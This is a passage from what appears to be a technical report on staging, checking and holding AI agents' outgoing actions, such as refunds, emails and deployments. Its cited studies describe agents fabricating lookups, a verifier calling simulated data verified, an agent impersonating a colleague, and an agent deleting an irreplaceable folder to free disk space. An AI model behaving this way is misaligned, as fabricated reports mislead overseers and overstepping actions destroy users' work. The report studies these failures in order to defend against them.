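An operator can at least choose the order of the actions. Atomix releases held actions in the order it recorded them, so the agent should request the refund before the email that describes it. The action most likely to fail should usually go first, unless it would do serious harm on its own. If the email contains a placeholder for the refund's receipt number, it can't leave until the refund has succeeded. The email could still fail after that, leaving a refund without an explanation, but this is less serious, and a person can fix it by trying the email again.

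### What current agent tools offer

Some systems treat an agent's work as a transaction without holding any outgoing actions. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If a cycle fails its check, the agent discards the changes to its files and removes the failed attempt from its memory. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6%, while Claude Code with the same underlying model scored 64.0%. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later work. This suggests that canceling a staged task should also clear the agent's memory of it, since a release agent that still treated the double charges as real could queue the same four actions again. The paper's definition of a transaction also covers outside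 actions, but its experiments tested only analysis in a workspace, where no actions had to leave the system.

Commercial tools mostly control individual calls. *Cordon*, drawing on documentation from spring 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain use lists of permitted actions, permission prompts and human approval to decide whether a call may run. None of these controls shows the reviewer the whole task with its pending actions.

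Sandboxes are also common. *TClone* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex runs code in an isolated workspace, and that OpenAI's Sandbox Agents can save snapshots of their environment and resume later. These features provide part of the shadow copy, but *TClone* found that existing environments generally don't let an agent branch off quickly from a person's live workspace and merge its changes back while the person keeps working. Some companies don't use a copy at all. The agent described in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) works on the developer's actual project. In its more cautious mode, each edit and shell command takes effect as soon as a person confirms it.

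Temporal and LangGraph, two widely used products for running long workflows, save each workflow's progress and retry failed steps. But Mohammadi and colleagues point out that neither has a general gate that holds a tool's outside effects until the task is ready to commit, though a programmer can write one in Temporal for a particular application.

The closest thing in common use is the transactional outbox, a pattern from business software. A program saves an outgoing message in the same database transaction as the change it reports, and a separate process sends the message after the transaction has committed. This ensures that a customer never gets a confirmation for an order that the database has lost. The pattern applies the crash-recovery rule for output, so it releases a message as soon as the data is safe, whether or not the message is true. A company that already uses the pattern could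 add a check before the sending process, but it would have to write that check itself.

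## How late agents' errors show, and which checks find them

A check can stop a bad release only if the mistake has left some trace and the check examines that trace. In the release agent's case, the bank statement contradicted the agent from the start, but the accountant did not open it until minute 40. Recent studies that trace agents' failures step by step similarly find that the mistake usually comes early, that evidence against it often turns up before the run ends, and that the failing agents mostly do not act on it.

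### Early mistakes, late symptoms

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of question-answering runs. Claude, a language model, read the full record of each run and identified the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. It also marked the symptom, the step at which the wrong answer went out as final or the run ended.

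In the Who&When runs, the median mistake came 18% of the way through. The median gap between mistake and symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run, though one gap lasted 126 steps. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original mistakes were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup the agent had never done.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), they did nothing about it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

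An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief. A staging layer should therefore treat a flag as a reason to block the release, because an agent that receives the flag only as advice may queue the same actions again.

These figures rely on a model's annotations, and no people checked a sample of them, although the model's chosen step was within one step of an earlier human label in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs. The study included only failed runs, and a run in which the agents fully corrected a mistake would probably have succeeded, so the finding that no response removed the error partly reflects how the runs were selected. The study also measures delay in steps, not minutes, and treats the symptom as the moment the wrong answer went out, which may be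 long before anyone notices. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study contains almost nothing like a refund or a mass email.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of coding agents, examined 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed. A model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed the runs and settled every label. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

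In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project.

"Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never got back on course. Half of the decisive errors left the agent at most one step to recover. But an operator who is holding the agent's outgoing actions can still cancel them after the agent can no longer recover, so for a hold, the delay of about ten steps before a sign of the error appears matters more.

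Zhao and colleagues also examined successful runs and found visible error signals about as common in them (74%) as in failed runs (72%). Before the point of no return, however, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Agents can evidently use these signals and often do, since they recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

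*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent recovered in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Most of these runs use the same set of terminal tasks as the coding study, so the two results are not fully independent. Many of the agents also ran on models that newer ones have since outperformed, so the exact rates have probably changed.

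### From steps to days

An agent can take many steps in a few minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, or about 13 seconds per action. At that pace, the ten steps before a coding agent's error becomes visible would take just over two minutes.

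But in deployed systems, it can take far longer for anyone to notice the sign of an error in a log. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents, and a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. In one case, error messages leaked into the notes that a model was summarizing. The model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it to the user.

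Thirteen hours is not a typical delay for agents' errors, because Wu counted only failures that escaped the automated checks and were later found. Many were faults in the surrounding software rather than wrong decisions by a model. Still, Wu's record is one of the few from a deployed agent that gives delays in hours and days.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% had raised no alert. People discovered such failures through audits, complaints or manual review. These incidents are a loose guide to agents' errors, because most public incidents did harm and because Bajaj counts the British Post Office's accounting software, whose errors went uncorrected for years, as an AI failure.

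If errors often take days to show, a 40-minute hold in which nobody looks for them will catch few. An operator can lengthen the hold, which requires a separate calculation, or run a check during it that finds evidence of errors sooner.

### Five checks that could end a hold

| Check | Failures within its reach | How long it takes | Would it catch the misread billing log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | 21% | Usually seconds to minutes | Only if a test compares the log with real payments |
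| Comparison with the live environment | 43% | Often tens of calls to tools and models | Yes, if it includes the bank statement |
| Independent model as judge | 74% | Seconds for one call, much longer if it gathers evidence | Only if it questions the agent's reading of the log |
| Human approval | 33% | Seconds to days, depending on the queue | Only if the person opens the log or the statement |
| Gradual exposure to a few users | Not assessed | As long as the users take to react | Perhaps, after some customers have received the email |

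The percentages come from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and are based on the annotating model's judgments of which checks could have detected and acted on each of the 95 errors. Nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The highest percentage calls for particular caution because it is a language model's estimate of how much an independent judge, most likely another language model, would catch.

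**Executable tests.** A test runs something and compares the result with a fixed expectation. Tests are fast, repeatable and good at catching malformed actions. For example, before a shell command runs, the checker in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) confirms that the program exists, the command is well formed and the program accepts each option. A well-formed command based on a false belief would still pass.

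Tests also tend to reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote them. In Wu's system, a component looked for a file in three places, and the real file was in none of them. The tests passed because their sample files followed the same wrong layout, and the component ran without its filter for five days. Another 67 checks had been running no code for months. Wu found that the system's standing checks could not have prevented any of the first 15 incidents, but that checks added afterward would have blocked at least half of the problem in 13 of them if it recurred. So tests are better at stopping a known mistake from recurring than at finding a new one.

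A test can also pass when the agent has done damage elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The build passed and the run counted as solved, but the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

**Comparison with the live environment.** This check inspects the current state of the systems involved instead of relying on the agent's account. *VeriCUA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. Each check takes tens of tool and model calls, roughly ten times as many as asking a model once for a verdict. That is too slow for a conversation but should be acceptable during a 40-minute hold. When VeriCUA works from a recording that lacks evidence about a requirement, it abstains, and the operator should keep holding the action.

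The comparison can fail if the checking program reads the same misleading source as the agent. If it reopened the billing log, it would also find two lines for each purchase, so it needs to read the bank statement instead. The comparison can also fail if the program lacks the access it needs. In Wu's 60-day incident, the operating system had blocked both a backup and the tools for diagnosing it. The tools returned empty results, which the software recorded as normal.

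**An independent model as judge.** A judge is a model that reads the agent's record and decides whether the work is sound. It can catch errors nobody wrote a test for, but its measured performance is well below the 74% in the table. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run. The best scores were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer tasks. Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but every judge tended either to flag correct runs or to miss real failures.

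Judging a run in progress is harder still. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already become unrecoverable. The model was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it found at most 28.8% of the unrecoverable runs, usually no earlier than the point when recovery became impossible. Giving it the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised that share from 18.2% to 28.8%. The judge for a staging area should therefore receive the user's original request as well as the outbox.

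Training the judge also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human labels, and it located mistakes better than the six much larger judges. When it chose among several attempts at each terminal task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A judge can also use tools and collect evidence, as in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), but running that system alongside an agent made the work take about ten times as long.

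**Human approval.** A person can know things that aren't in any log, such as how a customer will react to a second charge of $480. In Wu's system, the most productive way to find failures was to read the output as its recipient would. Approving a queue of requests is a different task, and how well it works depends on the reviewer's time and attention.

*READY or Not* (2026) calculates that when the assumed success rate of human review falls from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that must go to a person rises by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, no arrangement that still leaves some cases to the agent can exceed 77.5% reliability.

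Review also creates queues. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that when people spend longer checking AI drafts, they get closer to capacity and everything else waits longer. A small increase in review time can make the wait much longer. Suppose one manager receives eight requests an hour at random and spends an average of five minutes on each. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a request waits about 10 minutes before the manager gets to it. If the average review takes seven minutes, the wait is about 98 minutes.

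**Gradual exposure.** Software companies often release a new version to a few users first. An agent's operator could do the same with the email to 1,200 customers. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of writing back within an hour to question the overcharge. A first batch of 30 would bring at least one such reply 45% of the time, and a batch of 120 would do so 91% of the time, but the larger batch would also send a false message to 120 people. Gradual exposure doesn't help with the refund, which has only one recipient, or the announcement, which is public at once.

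No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured gradual exposure for agents' outgoing actions. In the nearest example, which is internal, Wu's software at first only raised an alert when its scheduled jobs differed from the intended list. It then rehearsed the correction, and made corrections automatically only after a week without differences.

A simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) shows why the delay before detection also matters. It modeled 50 purchasing agents, all reacting to the same price alert, at a company with a $250,000 loss limit. When a switch stopped the agents once recorded losses reached the limit, actual losses ran to 1.03 times the limit if the loss figures arrived instantly and 2.2 times if they arrived 50 time steps late. Every run stayed within the limit when part of it was reserved before each purchase to cover the loss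 that might remain after recovery. This worked only when the loss estimates were right, and it blocked most of the purchases in the rush. An operator can combine the two methods by capping how much may leave the system before the first results arrive.

### Judges with the same blind spots, and people who approve by habit

A second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of its runs. If a judge misses 10% of those errors, bad work gets through in 1% of all runs. If the judge instead shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the bad runs, bad work gets through in at least 5% of all runs.

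*TwinCheck* (2026), which presents a system for repairing agents' actions, lists this among the system's limitations because the agent and verifier come from the same model family. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a verifier approved something false in 44 of the 95 failed runs. Sometimes it accepted a fabricated fact, sometimes it reached the same wrong decision as the agent from the same inputs, and sometimes it checked the answer to the wrong question because another agent had garbled the task.

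A judge model from another company may help, but it could misread the billing log as the agent did, since two lines per purchase look like two charges. Giving the judge different evidence is probably more important. Given the bank statement, even the agent's own model would have a fair chance of noticing that each customer had paid once.

Reviewers who approve by habit create a similar problem, because their approval adds no information. No recent study appears to have measured how often people approve agents' actions this way, but a company can measure it for its own staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load, recording how long reviewers look at each request, and adding known errors to the queue to see how many they catch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the test should follow a request to the end, to confirm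 that a refusal stops the action. It mentions an approval gate that stopped working because a program it needed was missing.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the company fears. If a manager catches a misspelled name in an email, that shows only that the manager reads the emails. To test whether the manager would catch the release agent's mistake, the company would plant a well-written refund request based on a false reading of the log.

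An agent may still fail its task after a check correctly blocks an action. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules. After a block, agents found an acceptable way to finish in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in complex retail tasks. If a check blocks the release agent's refund, a person will probably have to answer the customer.

### Checking while the agent works on

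Checks can be slow. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, measured several ways of using models to verify a single output, and the slowest took up to 28.9 times as long as producing the output without a check. Their system, Sherlock, hides part of this delay by running checks in the background. It treats a task as a series of steps that feed into one another:

1. When a step finishes, Sherlock sends its output to a verifier and to the next steps at the same time.
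2. The next steps assume that the output is correct. They run ahead only as far as they can get before the verifier is due to finish.
3. If the verifier leaves the output essentially unchanged, Sherlock keeps the later work.
4. Otherwise it discards everything that depended on the output and reruns those steps from the corrected version.

The expected waste is (1 − m) × C, where m is the chance that the verifier leaves the output unchanged and C is the cost of the work done ahead, including its verification. If the verifier leaves 80% of outputs unchanged and the agent does $1 of work ahead, the average waste is 20 cents. In Ro and colleagues' tests, verifiers commonly left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged on instruction, coding and mathematics tasks.

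The gain depends on which finish line one uses:

| Set of tasks | Reduction in time until all steps have run | Reduction in time until all checks have finished |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 62.9% | 48.7% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% |

For outgoing actions, only the last column is relevant, because an email should not leave before its check is finished. Both columns compare Sherlock with the same system when it waits for each check before continuing. Accuracy was also 18.3% higher on average than with no checks, a benefit that came from the checks rather than the overlap. The agents ran on a small, eight-billion-parameter model, and their tasks sent nothing outside the system, so rollbacks left no effects behind. An agent with an outbox can get the same benefit if it holds its actions there until the checks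 finish.

Suppose the release agent's company needs 20 minutes to compare the billing log with the bank statement. If the company does this before the agent starts or after the agent finishes, a job without errors ends at minute 50. If it starts the comparison as soon as the agent has read the log, the result arrives at minute 20, and the actions can leave the system as soon as the agent finishes preparing them at minute 30. If the comparison exposes the mistake, the company discards 20 minutes of the agent's work, but no customer has seen any of it.

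### Where to spend a limited checking budget

When the budget for checks is limited, Sherlock gives priority to the steps where a fault would most damage the final answer. To identify these steps, Ro and colleagues inserted faults into more than 100 workflows and measured how much damage each one did. Faults in the last step did the most, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, followed by faults in steps that combine many inputs.

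The rule protects the accuracy of the answer, but an operator with outgoing actions also has to consider how much harm each one could do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple condition. Human review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the chance that the item is correct, r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs $10 and leaves a 5% chance of error. For a $480 refund, taking the whole amount as the loss, the company should review anything less than about 93% likely to be correct. For a mass email that could do $20,000 of damage, the threshold is just under 95%. If the agent is 94% likely to be right, the refund should go straight through and the email should wait for a person. However large the loss, the threshold never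 passes 95%, because the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time.

A more expensive check needs a similar justification. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) gives a formula for when such a check is worth using. Its extra cost must be no more than the loss from an error, times the chance that an earlier error is present, times the additional share of such errors it would catch. (The full formula also allows for new errors that the check cannot see.) Suppose the bank comparison costs $40 more than an ordinary test and would catch an additional 60% of misreadings, and that the agent misreads the log in 5% of cases. The comparison is then worth its extra cost if the possible loss is above about $1,333. The possible loss from the refund alone is smaller than that, but all four actions depend on the log, so the company can add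 their losses together. The model is purely theoretical, and its simulations test the mathematics, not real agents.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a review queue should prioritize items not only by how likely an error is, but also by how serious it would be, how easily the reviewer could fix it and how long the review would take.

A weak check is not worth running when a mistake would cause a large enough loss, because even a favorable result would not justify acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows this for an agent deciding whether to act on something it remembers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the memory is false, and a check gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If the check confirms the memory, the chance that the memory is false falls to about 2.7%. If doing nothing would cost $100, acting after a confirmation makes sense only when a mistake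 would cost less than about $3,700. Above that, the agent should not act on this check's result, and the company needs a better check before the action could be justified.

All these rules need estimates of how likely the agent is to be wrong, and the agent is a poor source for them. Agents are also poor at choosing what to check. *Safe Under Budget?* tested a small model on web tasks with too few checks to inspect all the safety evidence, and the model sometimes took actions with side effects anyway. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) cites an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents with a limited number of checks used most of them on memories that supported their existing plan. If the release agent had been free to choose ten checks, it might well have used them to confirm that ten more customers had two lines in the billing log.

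## How long email, payment, deployment and publishing systems already hold things

A check that takes 20 minutes is useful only if the action waits that long. Much of the software that agents act through already delays actions, because engineers and regulators had to deal with hasty senders, fraudsters and faulty updates long before agents existed. These holds range from 5 seconds for an email to about a week for some cryptocurrency withdrawals. An agent's operator can use some of them unchanged, but the shortest help only a person who notices a mistake immediately.

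### Email

Gmail's Undo button works by delaying the message after the user clicks Send. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists possible delays of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The only check in that time is the sender's second look, which may catch a wrong address or a missing attachment.

The older desktop version of Outlook can hold email for much longer. A user can set a rule that keeps every outgoing message in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Delay or schedule sending email messages*. KCKCC's *Delay sending e-mails in Outlook* warns that the computer has to be on and Outlook open when the time is up. Closing a laptop can therefore make the hold longer than the user intended. The new version of Outlook offers an undo window of at most 10 seconds, according to Microsoft. A September 2025 answer on Microsoft Q&A confirmed that users of the new version could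 schedule single messages but could not delay all of them automatically.

After Gmail's Undo Send window closes, the sender cannot recall the message (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*). By then the message is usually on someone else's server, and the protocol that carries mail between servers has no command for taking it back. Outlook can recall a message only when the sender and recipient belong to the same organization, which controls both mailboxes. The company with the release agent could recall a memo to its own staff, but not the email to 1,200 customers.

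Agents often don't get even the short cancellation windows. Gmail's Undo button is only in its web and phone apps, so a program that sends mail through Gmail's API bypasses it. The agent could instead save drafts through the API, and the operator's software could send them after a hold. Bulk email services make this more convenient. SendGrid, for example, lets senders schedule messages up to 72 hours ahead and cancel them until ten minutes before they are due.

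### Payments

Card payments have long had a hold between the authorization and the capture, the two entries that the release agent mistook for two charges. For most online payments, the shop has about a week after the authorization to capture the money. In that time it can check its stock, the delivery address and any signs of fraud. If it cancels the authorization, the customer never pays.

An agent that charges customers can use this two-stage process unchanged. It requests the authorization, and the operator's software collects the money once the task has passed its checks. But refunds have no comparable first stage, so the $480 refund would have to wait in the company's own outbox.

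A transfer over the main US wire system is final once it settles, and the sender's bank can then only ask for the money back. US consumers who send money abroad through a remittance company can generally cancel for a full refund within 30 minutes of paying, unless the recipient already has the money.

Since October 30, 2024, UK banks and other payment providers have had more time to investigate suspicious payments. They normally have to carry out a payment by the end of the business day after they receive the order, but they may now take longer if, by that deadline, they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and need more time to make inquiries with the customer or a third party (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). According to the government's policy note, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations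 2024*, the change was made because criminals trick people into sending them money, and a bank may need to reach the customer to find out whether this has happened.

Law firms describe the maximum delay differently. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) gives it as 72 hours beyond the usual deadline. The government's summary of the draft, which Addleshaw Goddard reproduces, allows four business days from receipt. For an order received on a Monday, both limits fall on Friday. For one received on a Thursday, the first falls on Monday and the second on Wednesday. The delay must also be no longer than necessary. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the provider must tell the payer about the delay and is liable to the payer, so a bank has a reason not to hold payments casually.

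This hold begins only when somebody becomes suspicious, so it is a poor model for silent errors. At minute 12, nobody suspects anything about the $480 refund. Later suspicion would not have helped under the UK rule either, because the rule covers fraud by other people and not the payer's own mistake.

In the European Union, by contrast, a 2024 regulation requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 9, 2025, and offer them since October 9, 2025. As the main new check, the payer's bank compares the recipient's name with the account number and warns of a mismatch before the payer approves the order.

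Ten seconds is enough for automatic screening but not for a phone call, so an agent's operator has to hold an instant payment before the order reaches the bank. The operator can do this by scheduling the payment. The ten seconds then start at the agreed time, and payers can generally revoke a scheduled payment until the end of the previous business day.

### Deployments

Companies that run large online services usually install a new version on a few machines, watch it for a set time, and then move on to more. At Amazon, a typical release waits at least an hour on the first machines in each location and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. The wait must also include enough activity, such as 100 requests of a certain type, because an hour without customers would not show whether the new version works. If error rates or response times get worse, software restores the old version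 without waiting for a person.

Apple offers iPhone app developers a slower schedule. An update goes automatically to 1% of users on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and, on the seventh day, everyone. The developer can pause the rollout for up to 30 days in total, but users who already have a bad update keep it until the developer publishes another.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file without such stages, sending it to Windows computers around the world. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the file pass. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but these smaller, more frequent files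 went to everyone at once. It later promised to release them in stages too.

A crash is easy to notice, so even a short first stage would probably have stopped that file. The release agent's faulty deployment is harder to catch because the servers report success. If the company had put the new version on only one of its 20 servers for the first hour, and orders were spread evenly, there would have been about a twentieth as many orders to clean up when the accountant found the problem at minute 40. An alarm on error rates would not have caught the problem sooner, but an alarm on the money collected per server probably would have, because the new version had stopped collecting any. When an agent deploys software, the operator should therefore monitor business results as well as the health of the machines.

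### Drafts, scheduled posts and embargoes

Publishing software usually separates writing from publishing. In WordPress, a post can remain a draft, wait for an editor's review or be scheduled for later. A user with the contributor role can write posts but can't publish them. If an operator gives an agent that role, WordPress holds the agent's posts with no time limit, and the agent doesn't control the software that enforces the hold.

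Scheduling a post is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval, because the post goes out unless someone intervenes. If the editor who meant to read it is ill, the website publishes it anyway.

Under an embargo, a company or scientific journal gives reporters a text early, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. Security researchers do something similar with software flaws. For example, Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In both cases the early readers can find mistakes and prepare a response, but the text has already left the system, and only their promise or their interest in a good relationship keeps it private. An embargoed email from an agent would therefore count as an external effect as soon as the agent sends it.

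### A week to challenge a withdrawal

Two longer holds give other people time to find something wrong. The first is on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Using Ethereum directly can be slow and expensive, so some services process transactions elsewhere and post the results and underlying data to it. An optimistic rollup is one such service, and Ethereum accepts its results unless somebody proves them wrong. Users must wait until the time for challenges has passed to move money back to Ethereum. The wait has typically been about a week, with seven days on OP Mainnet and a little over six on Arbitrum One.

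During that time, anyone running the right software can repeat the transactions and compare the results. A challenger who finds a false result starts a dispute, which narrows the disagreement to a single step of the calculation. A program on Ethereum then runs that step to determine which side is right. Both sides put up a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs.

Repeating the transactions takes far less than a week. The extra days are there mainly in case an attacker or heavy traffic keeps the challenge from reaching Ethereum. Stopping a false withdrawal requires only one honest checker with a working way to prove the result false. Until June 2024, OP Mainnet made withdrawals wait a week even though outsiders had no working way to do this, so the hold gave users little protection.

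Some companies pay the user immediately, for a fee, and collect the withdrawal themselves a week later. They can take this risk because they have checked the transactions. An operator could likewise let an accountant release a refund early after reading the bank statement, and hold the refunds that nobody has checked.

The dispute system is harder to apply to agents. Repeating a transaction gives an answer that both sides have to accept, but replaying the release agent would show only that it had processed the billing log as recorded. It would not answer the question of whether customers had paid twice.

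### Waiting before installing new software

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are code that others have published. They download JavaScript packages mainly from the npm registry and Python packages from PyPI. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version, thousands of projects may install it automatically within hours. Many projects therefore now wait several days before installing any new version, a practice called a cooldown.

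The first such waits were meant to protect projects from withdrawn packages. npm lets an author withdraw a version within 72 hours, which can break projects that have already adopted it (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). Renovate, a program that keeps packages up to date, added a waiting period for this reason in 2019. The newer waits are mostly meant to protect against attacks. By September 2026, npm, Yarn, Bundler and several other installation tools had added them (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). Dependabot, the update program of the code-hosting site GitHub, has waited three days by default since July (GitHub, 2026, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*).

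Past attacks provide good evidence of what such a wait would have prevented. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious versions of 15 packages. These versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) quotes the results of William Woodruff's earlier review of ten prominent attacks, but doubts that waiting is a real solution.

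| Evidence | Length of the wait | What the wait would have kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro, stolen credentials | 1 day | 36 of 41 malicious versions (88%) |
| Santos-Grueiro, stolen credentials | 7 days | 40 of 41 (98%) |
| Woodruff, prominent attacks | 7 days | 8 of 10 attacks |
| Woodruff, prominent attacks | 14 days | 9 of 10 attacks |

Several versions often came from one attack, so the first two rows contain less independent evidence than they seem to. A one-day wait would have kept out every malicious version in 10 of the 12 attacks. The one version missing from the seven-day figure has no known removal time, so a seven-day wait might have kept it out too.

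All these figures leave out undiscovered attacks. They also come from a period when most projects did not wait, and attackers can adapt. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, notes that scanners such as its own GuardDog detect a malicious package only if they have rules for the particular signs the attacker leaves. Woodruff's list includes the 2024 attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, whose malicious version was public for about five weeks. The figures are still good evidence that a short wait stops the common kind of attack. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reaches a similar conclusion from 21 widely reported incidents and argues that a three-day wait avoids most of them without delaying packages longer than necessary.

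Most of what a wait delays is harmless. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that blocked npm and PyPI packages until seven days after their release. In the first twelve days, its software refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. A developer who has to use last week's version usually loses little, but a customer waiting for a legitimate refund would notice a seven-day hold.

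Delaying security fixes leaves known vulnerabilities open, so Dependabot proposes these fixes immediately. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot, Renovate and Hex can each skip the wait when someone publishes a security warning about the version in use. A separately published warning is better evidence of urgency than a note in the new version, because an attacker could have written the note. An agent's operator should likewise not let an action skip the hold just because the agent has marked it urgent.

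Some of these waits have also failed unnoticed. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default: 4" in its settings where Dependabot expected "default-days: 4". Dependabot ignored the line and delayed nothing. The installation tool pnpm waits one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro found that it still installs a version less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements, unless the user has set the wait explicitly. Recent versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognize. An operator can test a hold more directly by queuing a harmless action and confirming that the system holds it.

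Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its wait by the end of April 2026, before the wait became the default. None of the 135 had dropped it entirely. Seven days was the most common choice, making up 64.3% of the general delays. The choice seems partly conventional, since 43 of the 75 projects that adopted the wait purely for security did so after a warning from a code-checking tool.

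### If everyone waits, who finds the problem?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that a cooldown works only because other people don't use one. Those people install the malicious version, get attacked and raise the alarm, which protects the people who waited. If everyone waited a week, Paterson argues, the attack would be discovered a week later.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies do much of the searching. They scan new packages as soon as they appear because finding malware first is good for business, and they can find it before it harms anyone. Woodruff also doubts that everyone will ever wait to install new packages.

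The reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognize. The attacks were online for a median of 3.1 hours, which is consistent with it, although that figure doesn't show who found each one. The reply is less convincing for XZ. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered that attack because logins on a test system took about half a second longer than they should have. He was running the new version, so a wait that applied to everyone would have delayed his discovery.

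Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new version before anyone can install it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the version while it waits, and the registry would tell the package's maintainers that it was queued. Maintainers who had not published anything would know at once that someone had stolen their password. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks instant publication will be hard to take away now that programmers are used to it.

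The objection that everyone waits and nobody checks is stronger for an agent's outbox than for software packages. No security company scans one firm's unsent emails, and customers can't write back about emails they haven't received. Nobody will check the held emails unless the operator arranges it.

An outbox could use a simple check like Paterson's notice to maintainers. When the release agent queued its email at minute 20, the outbox could have sent the accountant one line: "1,200 customers will hear that we charged them twice." An accountant who knows how card payments appear in the log might well have stopped the email before opening the bank statement.

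### Existing holds in the release agent's case

The table shows which of these holds would still have been open when the accountant found the mistake at minute 40.

| Action | Hold | Still open at minute 40? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, minute 5 | One hour on the first server | Yes, but that server has already handled some orders |
| Refund, minute 12 | None after the payment service accepts the request | No |
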